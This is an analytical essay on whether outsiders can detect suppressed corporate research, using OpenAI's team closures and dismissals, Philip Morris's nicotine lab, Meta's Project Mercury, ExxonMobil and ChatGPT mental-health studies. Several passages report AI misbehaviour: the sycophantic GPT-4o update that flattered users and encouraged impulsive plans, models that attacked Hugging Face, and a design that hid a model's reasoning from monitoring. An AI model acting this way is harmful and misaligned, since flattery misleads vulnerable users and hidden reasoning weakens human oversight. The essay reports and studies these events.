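OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It had about 20 members. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI closed the team within days. The company said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Losing both leaders would be enough to explain the closure, but a change in OpenAI's priorities may have caused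 both the resignations and the closure.

The team was certainly doing research. It had published its first results the previous December, and Leike wrote in his farewell message that more would come out soon. OpenAI published at least one of the team's studies after the closure. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), on identifying recognisable concepts inside a model, came out about three weeks later, with Leo Gao as lead author and Sutskever and Leike among the co-authors.

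Leike complained publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute" (computing power) and that its research was getting harder to do. Fortune (2024) reported that five people familiar with the team's work supported his account. OpenAI had publicly promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but later said the promise covered AI safety in general, not this team in particular. According to Futurism's *Closed Book*, William Saunders, another former member, said he left because the company was putting "newer, shinier products" first.

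Neither complaint mentions a withheld result. If researchers couldn't run an experiment because they lacked computing power, the risk would be unstudied, and Leike did not allege that executives feared what the experiment would show.

However, people leaving OpenAI at that time had a strong reason to say little. The standard exit agreement barred them for life from criticising the company, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI later said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not do so. Still, the lack of public accusations in May 2024 is only weak evidence that there was nothing to accuse the company of.

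Daniel Kokotajlo, a former AI governance researcher at OpenAI, said he gave up his shares so that he could speak freely. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his claim of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities. He said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing influence over what staff could publish. He also estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate about AI risks crucial.

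The unnamed former employee quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research* remembered that Superalignment was mostly free to publish. Both accounts could be true if the rules affected some kinds of research more than others. Superalignment mostly developed technical methods, while most complaints about publishing at OpenAI come from people who worked on policy, governance or economics.

Kokotajlo also said that some of the Superalignment researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. This evidence suggests that OpenAI reduced or dispersed the research, and the publicly known complaints can explain that without assuming the company hid a result.

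### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team, which OpenAI disbanded in October 2024, is a more plausible place to look for withheld work, because its leader, Miles Brundage, had complained about constraints on publishing. But he may have had other reasons to leave too. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, describes how Brundage's job had narrowed as OpenAI hired senior policy staff, and suggests that losing his economists to the new chief economist may have finally prompted him to leave, though Brundage didn't say so himself.

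The economists' research continued, but Brundage didn't say which teams the other staff would join, so outsiders can't easily check what became of their work.

OpenAI also offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to its models for independent research. He had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to. If OpenAI had been hiding an alarming result about its models, helping him study them would have risked exposing it. The offer is therefore evidence against suppression, but only slight evidence, because much of his work was on policy, and access to a model would not reveal, for example, an internal study of how prepared the company was.

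OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team in early 2026. It moved all seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, whose author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left the company by August.

Despite its name, this team did a different job from Superalignment. Data Phoenix reports that OpenAI formed it in September 2024 to help explain the company's mission and the impact of AI to employees and the public, and to keep internal operations consistent with the mission. Such a team could have written an unwelcome memo but was much less likely to have an unpublished experiment. Press accounts of the closure mention neither an unfinished study nor a complaint about withheld findings.

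### A closure that OpenAI denies

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety.

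Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that both sides describe much the same arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate risks. They disagree about whether to call the arrangement a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and the group's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to work on AI that can improve itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

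OpenAI closed the team only weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, which looked suspicious. But the company had already disclosed the attack, so the closure could not have hidden it. It also later published a system card for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin worries that no single team now has an overall view of the risks. If that is right, a danger that arises only when several capabilities combine could go unstudied, even though each capability has a specialist.

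Adnkronos says the series of team closures at OpenAI can hardly be an organisational coincidence. The closures may well reflect declining support for separate teams on long-term risk, which would explain all of them even if OpenAI had suppressed no findings. A longer list of closed teams is therefore stronger evidence about OpenAI's priorities than about its unpublished results.

### Microsoft's ethics team

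Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported. The team had about 30 people in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. The layoffs were part of 10,000 job cuts across the company, and Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI.

The journalists also learned of an internal memo in which the team had warned that Microsoft's image generator could imitate artists closely enough to threaten their income. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

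The team did have unpublished bad news, but its closure gave outsiders little evidence of that. Companywide job cuts are enough to explain why Microsoft closed a team it had already reduced by three quarters. The journalists established that the memo existed by obtaining it.

### Details that make a closure more informative

A closure is stronger evidence of suppression if it comes soon after a result. An outsider needs to date the result, using a trial protocol or a school that took part, because a closure often follows some event that looks important in hindsight. If the tutoring company closed its education team a week after the researchers analysed the exam results, cost would be a less convincing explanation than if it had closed the team halfway through the trial.

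Withdrawn papers and cancelled talks show that the researchers thought they had something to present. An outsider should save conference programmes, because organisers may later change them. Researchers also withdraw papers when they find mistakes, so it matters whether a corrected version appears. If the researchers say they still trust the result but can't present it, a mistake is an unlikely explanation.

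Loss of access to data is harder to see from outside. In a normal reorganisation, researchers who move to another team can often take a project with them. Researchers who keep their jobs but lose access to the pupils' exam results can't finish the study. A privacy rule might explain the loss of access, but it should then apply to other researchers who use pupils' records. Schools or university partners that supplied data may be the first outsiders to notice, when the company stops answering their questions about it.

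The most telling pattern is probably when a company closes one line of research but continues similar ones. The tutoring company might close the group that measures what pupils lose by relying on the chatbot and keep the group that measures what they gain. As with the job postings for the same two subjects, the contrast would suggest that the company disliked the first subject, but not that it already had a result.

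In the earlier example, the chance of suppression was 51% once an outsider knew that the company had finished a trial it never published. Suppose the company also closed the research group that ran the trial, and no other group, within a month of the trial. If a company with a suppressed finding is four times as likely to do this as a company without one, the chance rises to 81%. Further details should add less, since one manager's decision could cause the closure, the cancelled talk and the loss of data.

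None of OpenAI's team closures is publicly known to have had this combination. Some Superalignment researchers moved to similar projects, the economists from AGI Readiness kept working, and specialists took over the separate Preparedness subjects.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had signed a public letter calling for slower AI development.

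*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times, describes what led to the dismissals. On 1 September, The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and the company began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had worked on the METR investigation. They asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt.

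The researchers' accounts and OpenAI's replies, as reported there and in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, are as follows.

| Researcher's account | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|
| Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. | The mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. |
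| Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing company secrets. | All three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and more than once. |
| Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked to lose that access, then opened a message by mistake and reported it. | The company had no problem with the access itself. |
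| All three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. Balesni called the dismissals pretextual. | The company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. |

OpenAI also said that using Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. In a statement on 9 October, OpenAI said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the three described in their open letter, but it did not say what the breach was. Financial Express reprints the statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

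These accounts don't establish whether OpenAI's reasons were genuine. Privacy is a good reason not to publish details about former employees, but if the former employees' account is right, the company also refused to give those details to them, which privacy doesn't explain. It would help to know whether OpenAI has dismissed people in other departments for similar messages and contact with outsiders. If it normally gives them a warning, the claim of pretext becomes more plausible.

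### What the dismissals show about hidden results

Even if OpenAI did punish the three for their views on safety, that would not show it was hiding a study. Balesni and Korbak had campaigned against model designs that would stop people from reading a model's reasoning. They needed no unpublished data to make that argument or to annoy executives with it. The most damaging investigation they had worked on was already public, because METR had released its report on Hugging Face in late August.

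In the public statements that news outlets quote, none of the three identifies a result that OpenAI withheld. In their open letter, they ask the company to keep its promises on outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let safety researchers talk to outsiders. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations and pointed to its published research on monitoring and to Astra's system card. These publications can't show what OpenAI has left out, but they show that the company had not stopped publishing on the subject.

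An earlier dismissal may also have been punishment for a warning rather than a finding. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of Superalignment, for allegedly leaking information. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also said the company told him it was dismissing him instead of giving him a warning because of his memo raising security concerns.

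A dismissal can still show that researchers are under pressure, and it can create that pressure whatever the real reason for it. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". These are second-hand reports from people in a dispute with the company, but at least some people at OpenAI have very likely become more cautious.

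That caution affects how outsiders should interpret silence from employees. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company has an unpublished study, and a 40% chance that an employee would reveal it if it existed. If nobody reveals one, the chance that it exists falls to 38%. If fear halves the chance that an employee would speak, to 20%, the chance that the study exists falls only to 44%.

OpenAI has continued to work with outside organisations since the dismissals. In October it announced that researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had assessed its safety systems from inside the company as a pilot. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. The redactions are more direct evidence of unpublished results than the dismissals, because METR knows that the redacted material exists. They don't show whether OpenAI was protecting trade secrets,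 such as the model designs at the centre of the leak inquiry, or removing something embarrassing. METR could help outsiders judge by stating, without revealing the details, whether the redactions changed any of its conclusions about risk.

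## Cases in which internal records were later opened

Lawsuits and congressional hearings occasionally reveal what a company's researchers found years earlier. Outsiders can then check whether the signs visible at the time would have led them to the right answer. The best-documented case comes from the tobacco industry.

### Philip Morris's nicotine laboratory

In 1980 Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, a psychologist who studied drug dependence at the University of Minnesota. He had published a study of monkeys that dosed themselves with alcohol and a sleeping drug, according to Salon's *Civil warrior* (2000). Other researchers in his field could have guessed that a cigarette company might want him to study nicotine dependence.

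Victor DeNoble later described his job at Philip Morris under oath in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, as a witness for the US government in its lawsuit against the company. Philip Morris wanted a substitute for nicotine that would be as rewarding to the brain but easier on the heart. To compare the candidates with nicotine, DeNoble, his colleague Paul Mele and a few assistants needed to measure how rewarding nicotine was.

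Researchers gave rats two levers, one that released nicotine into a vein and one that did nothing. The rats kept pressing the nicotine lever, more and more often, and pressed it more when the researchers reduced the dose. A drug that blocks nicotine in the brain stopped the behaviour, but one that blocks it only in the rest of the body did not, so the rats were pressing for nicotine's effect on the brain.

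DeNoble called nicotine a "weak reinforcer" in rats, which will work harder for cocaine. He said that self-administration is only one of the signs that a drug may be addictive, and did not claim that it proved addiction. At least three published studies had already reported that rats would take nicotine, but those experiments also involved food, which made the results harder to interpret.

Philip Morris approved a paper on the experiment in January 1983. The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it after peer review and scheduled it for September, but in July managers told DeNoble to withdraw the paper and cancel a conference poster on the same work. He thinks his manager told him that the subject was sensitive and the timing was wrong.

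On 5 April 1984 the same manager praised the team's work, then told DeNoble that the company was ending animal research at once and that he had to kill the rats. Three months earlier, managers had told him to expand the laboratory. When he went back the following week, the cages, equipment and data were gone. He says he was told that the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation.

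| Year | Sign | Who outside the company could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Philip Morris hires a specialist in drug self-administration | Researchers in his field |
| 1983 | DeNoble withdraws an accepted paper and a poster | The journal's editor and reviewers, and a colleague who had read the draft |
| 1984 | The laboratory closes | Friends of the staff and their next employers |
| 1986 | DeNoble and Mele present their Philip Morris experiments at two conferences | Anyone in the audience who knew where they had worked |

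The hiring correctly suggested that Philip Morris was studying nicotine's effect on the brain, but the search for a safer substitute would also have explained it. The withdrawn paper was much more informative. It had already been written, and independent reviewers had found its methods good enough to publish, so two of the most common innocent explanations, lack of effort to write up the result and weak methods, no longer applied. DeNoble might still have found a mistake, but he sent the paper to the same journal again in 1986, which he is unlikely to have done if he had stopped trusting the result.

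He did so without permission, which the company had refused the year before. After the two conference talks, a company lawyer wrote to remind him of his lifelong confidentiality agreement and then to threaten action. DeNoble withdrew the paper a second time. The laboratory had already published another paper, on where nicotine acts in the brain. So by the autumn of 1986, more than seven years before Congress took up the subject, an attentive outsider could have known that Philip Morris had run nicotine experiments on rats.

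Outsiders could not see the best evidence of the company's motive. DeNoble testified that managers encouraged him to publish only one study, in which rats that had received nicotine regularly behaved no differently when it stopped. The absence of withdrawal symptoms suggested that nicotine did not cause physical dependence, and an internal memo from March 1983 called this result the "most important for PM and the industry". The same laboratory did both studies, so weak methods or lack of time are unlikely to explain why managers wanted only one published.

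The laboratory's closure would have been less useful to an outsider, even one who heard about it. DeNoble first described his results to executives in January 1982, and the laboratory stayed open for another 27 months. Anyone looking for a team that closed within weeks of a bad result would have dismissed the connection. Allowing a gap of two or three years would catch cases like this one, but also many closures unrelated to any finding.

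Some of the laboratory's other work looks as much like a trade secret as a suppressed finding. The team found that acetaldehyde, a chemical in cigarette smoke, strengthened nicotine's effect on rats. Philip Morris gave the chemical a code name and kept the research confidential, but it also asked for more research, and executives discussed using the finding in a new product. DeNoble does not know whether the company ever used it.

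The withdrawn study became public in March 1994, when the head of the Food and Drug Administration mentioned it at a congressional hearing and the subcommittee's chairman, Henry Waxman, released it the following week. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Philip Morris denied that its research had found nicotine addictive or that it had suppressed the results. According to Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine*, the company also pointed out that it had let DeNoble publish some nicotine studies, but would not comment on this one. Waxman himself thought the company probably had no legal duty to publish.

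When DeNoble and Mele testified to Congress that April, Steven Parrish, a senior vice president, replied that DeNoble had made his findings more dramatic over time, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times (1994). DeNoble's later testimony about the rats is fairly restrained, so the objection barely weakens that result. His account of why the laboratory closed depends more on his memory of conversations. But the company's letters confirm that it was still preventing publication in 1986, and the memo shows which result it valued, so the self-administration study was a suppressed finding.

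### Meta's Project Mercury

The records on Project Mercury are newer and less complete, and Meta disputes what they mean. Most of what outsiders know comes from *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by lawyers for school districts that are suing Meta and other social media companies. The brief quotes internal documents, but the lawyers chose the quotations to support their case.

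In late 2019, Meta's researchers designed an experiment that would ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who kept using them. They planned to work with the survey firm Nielsen and combine questionnaires with records of app and phone use. In a pilot, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and less comparing of themselves with others. A slide deck from September 2020 records the result. Meta then halted the project and did not publish the result.

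According to the lawyers, Meta said at the time that bad press about the company had biased the participants' answers. But Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, asked whether media coverage could explain the whole effect, and one employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that withholding bad results would look like what tobacco companies had done.

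News reports claimed slightly more than the documents showed. An early version of the Reuters story, preserved as KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege*, attributed the harm to Instagram as well as Facebook and reported that staff had assured Clegg the conclusions were valid. The later version, Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), mentions only Facebook and no longer describes the remark as an assurance to Clegg.

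### The dispute about expectations

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, gave a fuller explanation in social media posts quoted in Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025). He said the pilot was a first stage, meant to check whether the researchers could overcome "expectation effects", and that the project ended because they could not. In his account, the pilot found only that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them felt better without it. Fast Company reports him as implying that the disappointment in the documents was about the failure to overcome these effects, not about the pilot's result.

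He describes a real problem. Patients in a drug trial don't know whether they have the drug or a sugar pill, but people who give up Facebook know they have done so. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, so if the people who quit report feeling better, being asked to quit probably caused the difference. But this doesn't show whether they feel better because Facebook had been making them unhappy or because they had read that it makes people unhappy.

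Stone's description of the result doesn't settle the question either. Suppose quitting improves well-being by four points among people who believed Facebook was bad for them and not at all among everyone else. The belief might have caused the improvement. But some people may believe this because they have noticed how Facebook makes them feel, and in that case the experiment has found a real harm to them.

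Researchers could separate the effect of a break from the effect of expecting it to help by changing what participants expect. They might tell half of the people who quit that a break usually helps and the other half that it usually makes no difference. If both halves improved equally, expectations would be a poor explanation. The posts that Legal Reader quotes do not describe what Meta's pilot did to counter expectations, or how the company decided that the pilot had failed.

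Stone also said that published deactivation studies, in which people give up social media for a while, show the same effect. This makes a cover-up somewhat less plausible, because others had already reported the result Meta would have been hiding. But it also makes the decision not to publish harder to explain, because Meta could have released the pilot as a confirmation and described its flaws. The researchers had thought their design was of "much higher quality" than the outside studies.

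According to the brief, a Meta data scientist in December 2020 cited an experiment's finding that a month away from Facebook improved people's own ratings of their well-being. The lawyers' summary doesn't say who ran the experiment. A benefit over a month would make it less likely that the one-week pilot had measured only a brief lift from trying something new. It would not answer Stone's objection, because those participants also knew they had quit.

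One way to test Meta's explanation is to look at the methods of a reassuring study it did publish. The lawyers say Meta surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users in 2018 and found that 3.1% had severe "problematic use", roughly a lack of control that damages sleep, work or relationships, while 55% had a mild form. Meta published the 3.1% as an upper limit. The next year, a survey of 42,000 people in several countries, with revised questions, found a figure of 12.5%, which the lawyers say Meta never released.

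Both surveys relied on self-reports, as the Mercury pilot did, so Meta was evidently willing to publish research based on them. But an experiment makes a claim about cause, which is bolder than a survey's claim, and a careful researcher could reasonably want better evidence before publishing it. Meta's staff were also discussing bias in the answers years before the lawsuit's lawyers saw the documents, which counts in the company's favour because it shows that Meta did not invent that explanation for the court.

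If the school districts are right, Meta suppressed the pilot's result and avoided the month-long experiment that should have followed. If Meta is right, it had other reasons for not publishing the pilot. A plan written before the pilot, stating what result would end the project, would help considerably in deciding which account is correct.

### What outsiders could have seen of Mercury

Outsiders looking for the usual signs of a withheld study would probably have missed Project Mercury. Neither the court papers nor the news reports mention a cancelled talk, a closed team or a withdrawn paper connected with it. Nielsen's staff knew about the study, and the participants knew somebody had asked them to stop using Facebook, but they had no particular reason to tell a journalist.

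In December 2020, Facebook answered written questions from the US Senate. Two of them asked whether it could determine if heavier use by teenage girls correlated with more signs of depression, and with more signs of anxiety. It answered "No" to both. This was the clearest public statement at the time, and a reader could easily have concluded from it that the company had never studied Facebook's effect on mood, although the pilot had already finished.

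The school districts call those answers a lie. The pilot alone doesn't prove that, because the senators had asked about teenage girls and the quoted results don't give the participants' ages. The lawyers also rely on other documents, including a 2017 list of known harms to teenagers. It is safer for an outsider to read a denial as narrowly as its wording allows and then ask about everyone it leaves out.

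Outsiders got better evidence in 2021, when a whistleblower leaked Meta's surveys of how Instagram users felt. No account of the leak quoted in the lawsuit mentions Mercury, but the leak showed that Meta was actively researching well-being and did not volunteer the results. After that, it was reasonable to think it highly likely that Meta had other unpublished studies.

### The lawsuits in late 2026

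Courts have not settled why Meta stopped the project. When the brief appeared in November 2025, the documents it quotes were not public, and Meta had asked the court to strike them. Insurance Journal reported that Stone said the company objected only to how broadly the plaintiffs wanted to unseal documents.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order* later allowed one of the districts, Breathitt County in Kentucky, to take its claims to trial. Such an order means that a jury could reasonably agree with the plaintiffs, but it does not endorse their account. All the companies had settled by May 2026, so there was no trial. The settlements totaled $27 million, according to public records cited in Cyprus Mail's *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026).

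The states' case against Meta ended similarly. In its *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made no finding about the particular statements the states considered deceptive, because neither side had identified them. *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Meta settled with nearly all the states in August, several days into the trial, for more than $18 billion. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) gives the amount as $17.1 billion.

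Individual users have also sued. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. At the end of October, Meta settled with the last plaintiff suing it in the second such trial, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Meta denies that it designed its platforms to addict young people.

Outsiders can't learn from a negligence verdict why a company stopped a particular study, and they learn even less from a settlement. The next opportunity to find out may come in January 2027, when the Tucson school district's case is due for trial, according to *Tech Oversight Project Statement on Big Tech’s MDL Settlement* (2026). Tucson is one of the districts behind the Mercury brief, and it too may settle.

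### ExxonMobil's published research

ExxonMobil's scientists published their climate research in journals, so nobody had to infer that the studies existed. The dispute is about what the company told the public.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared 187 documents from ExxonMobil and its predecessors, Exxon and Mobil. These included internal papers, scientific publications and 36 paid advertisements in The New York Times, written in the style of opinion articles. The study recorded whether each document acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, or cast doubt on it.

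| Type of document | Acknowledged human-caused climate change |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 83% |
| Internal documents | 80% |
| Advertisements | 12% |

Supran and Oreskes found that 80% of ExxonMobil's internal documents acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by people, while 81% of its advertisements expressed doubt. Scientists also had doubts in the early years, so Supran and Oreskes did not count it against the company if a document from before 1991 questioned whether the climate was warming, or if one from before 1996 questioned whether people were responsible. The internal documents are mostly older than the advertisements, but the pattern was the same when they compared only the years that overlapped. The 80% may not hold for the company's files as a whole, because it is based on 32 internal documents that journalists, campaigners or the company had made public.

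ExxonMobil "unequivocally" rejected the allegation that it had suppressed climate research. It pointed to more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists and accused its critics of cherry-picking statements. The articles are a good answer to the narrow charge of suppression. Supran and Oreskes agree that ExxonMobil contributed to climate science, and stress that they studied how it communicated the research, not whether it hid it. They conclude that the company misled the public.

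An outsider looking for signs of a hidden study would have found that the company's researchers published on the subject they worked on, and could have stopped there. It would have been more useful to compare their journal papers with the company's advertisements, which anyone with access to a good library could have done in the 1990s. A disclosure order would have done little for newspaper readers who had never heard of the papers. Before deciding that a company is silent about a risk, it is therefore worth checking whether its scientists have already described the risk somewhere its customers don't look.

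### Why these cases cannot give a rate of false alarms

At Philip Morris, a withdrawn paper and a closed laboratory accompanied a suppressed finding. We can't estimate how often this happens from the companies in this section, since investigators opened their files because somebody already suspected them. Companies that withdrew a paper for an ordinary reason seldom end up in court.

Because some cases are more likely to become public than others, even a simple count of the known cases is distorted. Suppose that 100 companies each suppress a finding, and 40 of them close the laboratory that produced it. Scientists who have lost their laboratory may be more willing to talk, so perhaps half of those 40 cases come to light, compared with a tenth of the other 60. The public then learns of 26 cases, and 20 of them (77%) involve a closed laboratory, although the true share is 40%.

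Someone who knew the true share would still need to know how often laboratories close at companies that kept a study unpublished for innocent reasons, and lawsuits over suppression don't reveal that. In the earlier example, an outsider who knew that a company had an unpublished study put the chance of suppression at 51%. News of a closure raises that chance to 98% if 1% of the innocent companies also close the laboratory, but only to 68% if 20% of them do.

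Court records also overrepresent studies that took place. DeNoble's experiments left annual reports, memos and a manuscript, while a study that a manager informally talked someone out of may leave no record. Except in fields such as medicine, where public registries list many trials before they begin, a lawyer who asks for every document about a study will get many from a company that ran one and almost none from a company that never looked. It is hard to sue the second company for concealment, so cases like these will make suppression seem more common, relative to neglect, than it is.

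A fairer test would start from possible signs of withholding, such as withdrawn papers, rather than from known scandals. Someone could list every accepted paper that companies in one industry withdrew over ten years, then find out why. That would be slow, and many companies would refuse to answer, but ordinary explanations would at least have a chance of being counted. The same could be done for teams that companies closed, including those at OpenAI.

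Finally, none of these cases involves a developer of frontier AI models studying those models. Meta develops AI models, but Mercury was about a social network. The difference could matter because testing an AI model can take fewer people and less equipment. Philip Morris had to recruit a specialist, build a laboratory and bring in animals at night to keep colleagues from noticing. An AI company can test a model for a dangerous behaviour in an afternoon, with existing staff and computers, and outsiders would see nothing. A trial of how a chatbot affects pupils or patients would be closer to DeNoble's work or Mercury, because it needs participants and takes months, so outsiders would have more to notice.

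## A case with mixed evidence: ChatGPT and its users' mental health

Outsiders know that OpenAI has studied how ChatGPT affects its users' mental health because it has published some of the results. They know less about which parts of the risk it studied, and when. Users and bereaved families have sued the company, alleging that the chatbot fed delusions or encouraged suicide. OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support, as quoted in The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions* (2026).

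Some OpenAI staff were worried about vulnerable users before ChatGPT existed. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how an earlier OpenAI model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Her tests show that someone at OpenAI had thought of the risk, though they were not a systematic study of ChatGPT.

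### The studies of March 2025

In May 2024 OpenAI presented a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT, and some outside testers told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when they finished. OpenAI researchers then worked with the MIT Media Lab on two studies of emotional attachment, released on 21 March 2025.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first study, which used data from the platform. To protect privacy, the researchers used AI classifiers instead of human readers to search more than three million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. They compared a random sample of people who used the voice feature with its heaviest users, those who ranked in the top 1,000 on at least one day. Most of the heavy users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a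 small number showed emotional cues in more than half of their conversations.

The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial. The researchers asked adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the trial. They assigned participants to nine groups, one for each combination of three chatbot versions (text, neutral voice and engaging voice) and three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal and free choice). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

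The heaviest users fared worst on all four measures. But the trial assigned people to a version and a topic, not to an amount of use, so it can't show that heavy use caused the harm. Phang and colleagues found that people who socialised less at the start later used the chatbot slightly more. The correlation between time spent with the chatbot and the change in socialising was −0.22, so usage accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that change. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and only 39% of the 2,539 people recruited completed it.

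Both studies excluded anyone who reported being under 18, and the trial did not measure delusions or suicidal thoughts. The trial's heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, whereas some of the people in the Times investigation used ChatGPT for many hours.

Attentive outsiders could have known about this research four months before its release. In mid-November 2024, a survey about whether people considered ChatGPT a friend popped up on its website, and 4,076 people responded. A company would be unlikely to ask about this unless it was interested in emotional attachment, so the survey was strong evidence that a study was under way, though outsiders could not learn the result from it.

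OpenAI published the result even though it was unwelcome for a company that wants people to use its product more. Sandhini Agarwal, one of the OpenAI researchers, said in Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* that the aim was to "nudge the industry" towards considering well-being as chatbots become more like companions. Withholding the trial would also have been awkward because university researchers had run it and registered their questions in advance.

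The public summary, OpenAI and MIT's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), gives the general link between long daily use and worse outcomes less prominence than the papers do. Its first finding is that emotional engagement is rare, and the link appears in the fifth of six points. A hurried reader might miss it, but both papers mention it in their abstracts, so nobody suppressed it.

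### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI promised broader testing in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and published a fuller account on 2 May.

In that account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers had felt the model was "slightly off". It released the update anyway because its standard tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no "specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy", meaning pre-release tests for excessive flattery and agreement, and it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of its pre-release checks.

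Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more definite warning. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the update was too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says staff had discussed the risk for a while but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem among themselves and passed on a vaguer concern. The dated messages would show what the people who approved the release knew.

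In either version, the testers had an opinion but no measurement, so at the time of release people at the company had noticed the risk of flattery but had not studied it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that OpenAI's public safety commitments had promised "rigorous measurement". An outsider who believed this promise would have assumed that OpenAI had tested for flattery, and might have concluded that it was hiding the result.

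Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, estimates in an essay reprinted as DT Next's *Moral hazard* (2025) that a basic version of the test needs less than $10 of computing power, and Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Cost is therefore a poor excuse, but that doesn't show that OpenAI avoided the test because it feared the result. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on such tests had already begun. Citing four employees, they also report that people who tried the update were more likely to come back daily, which would have given managers a commercial reason to release it even if they didn't expect a bad result.

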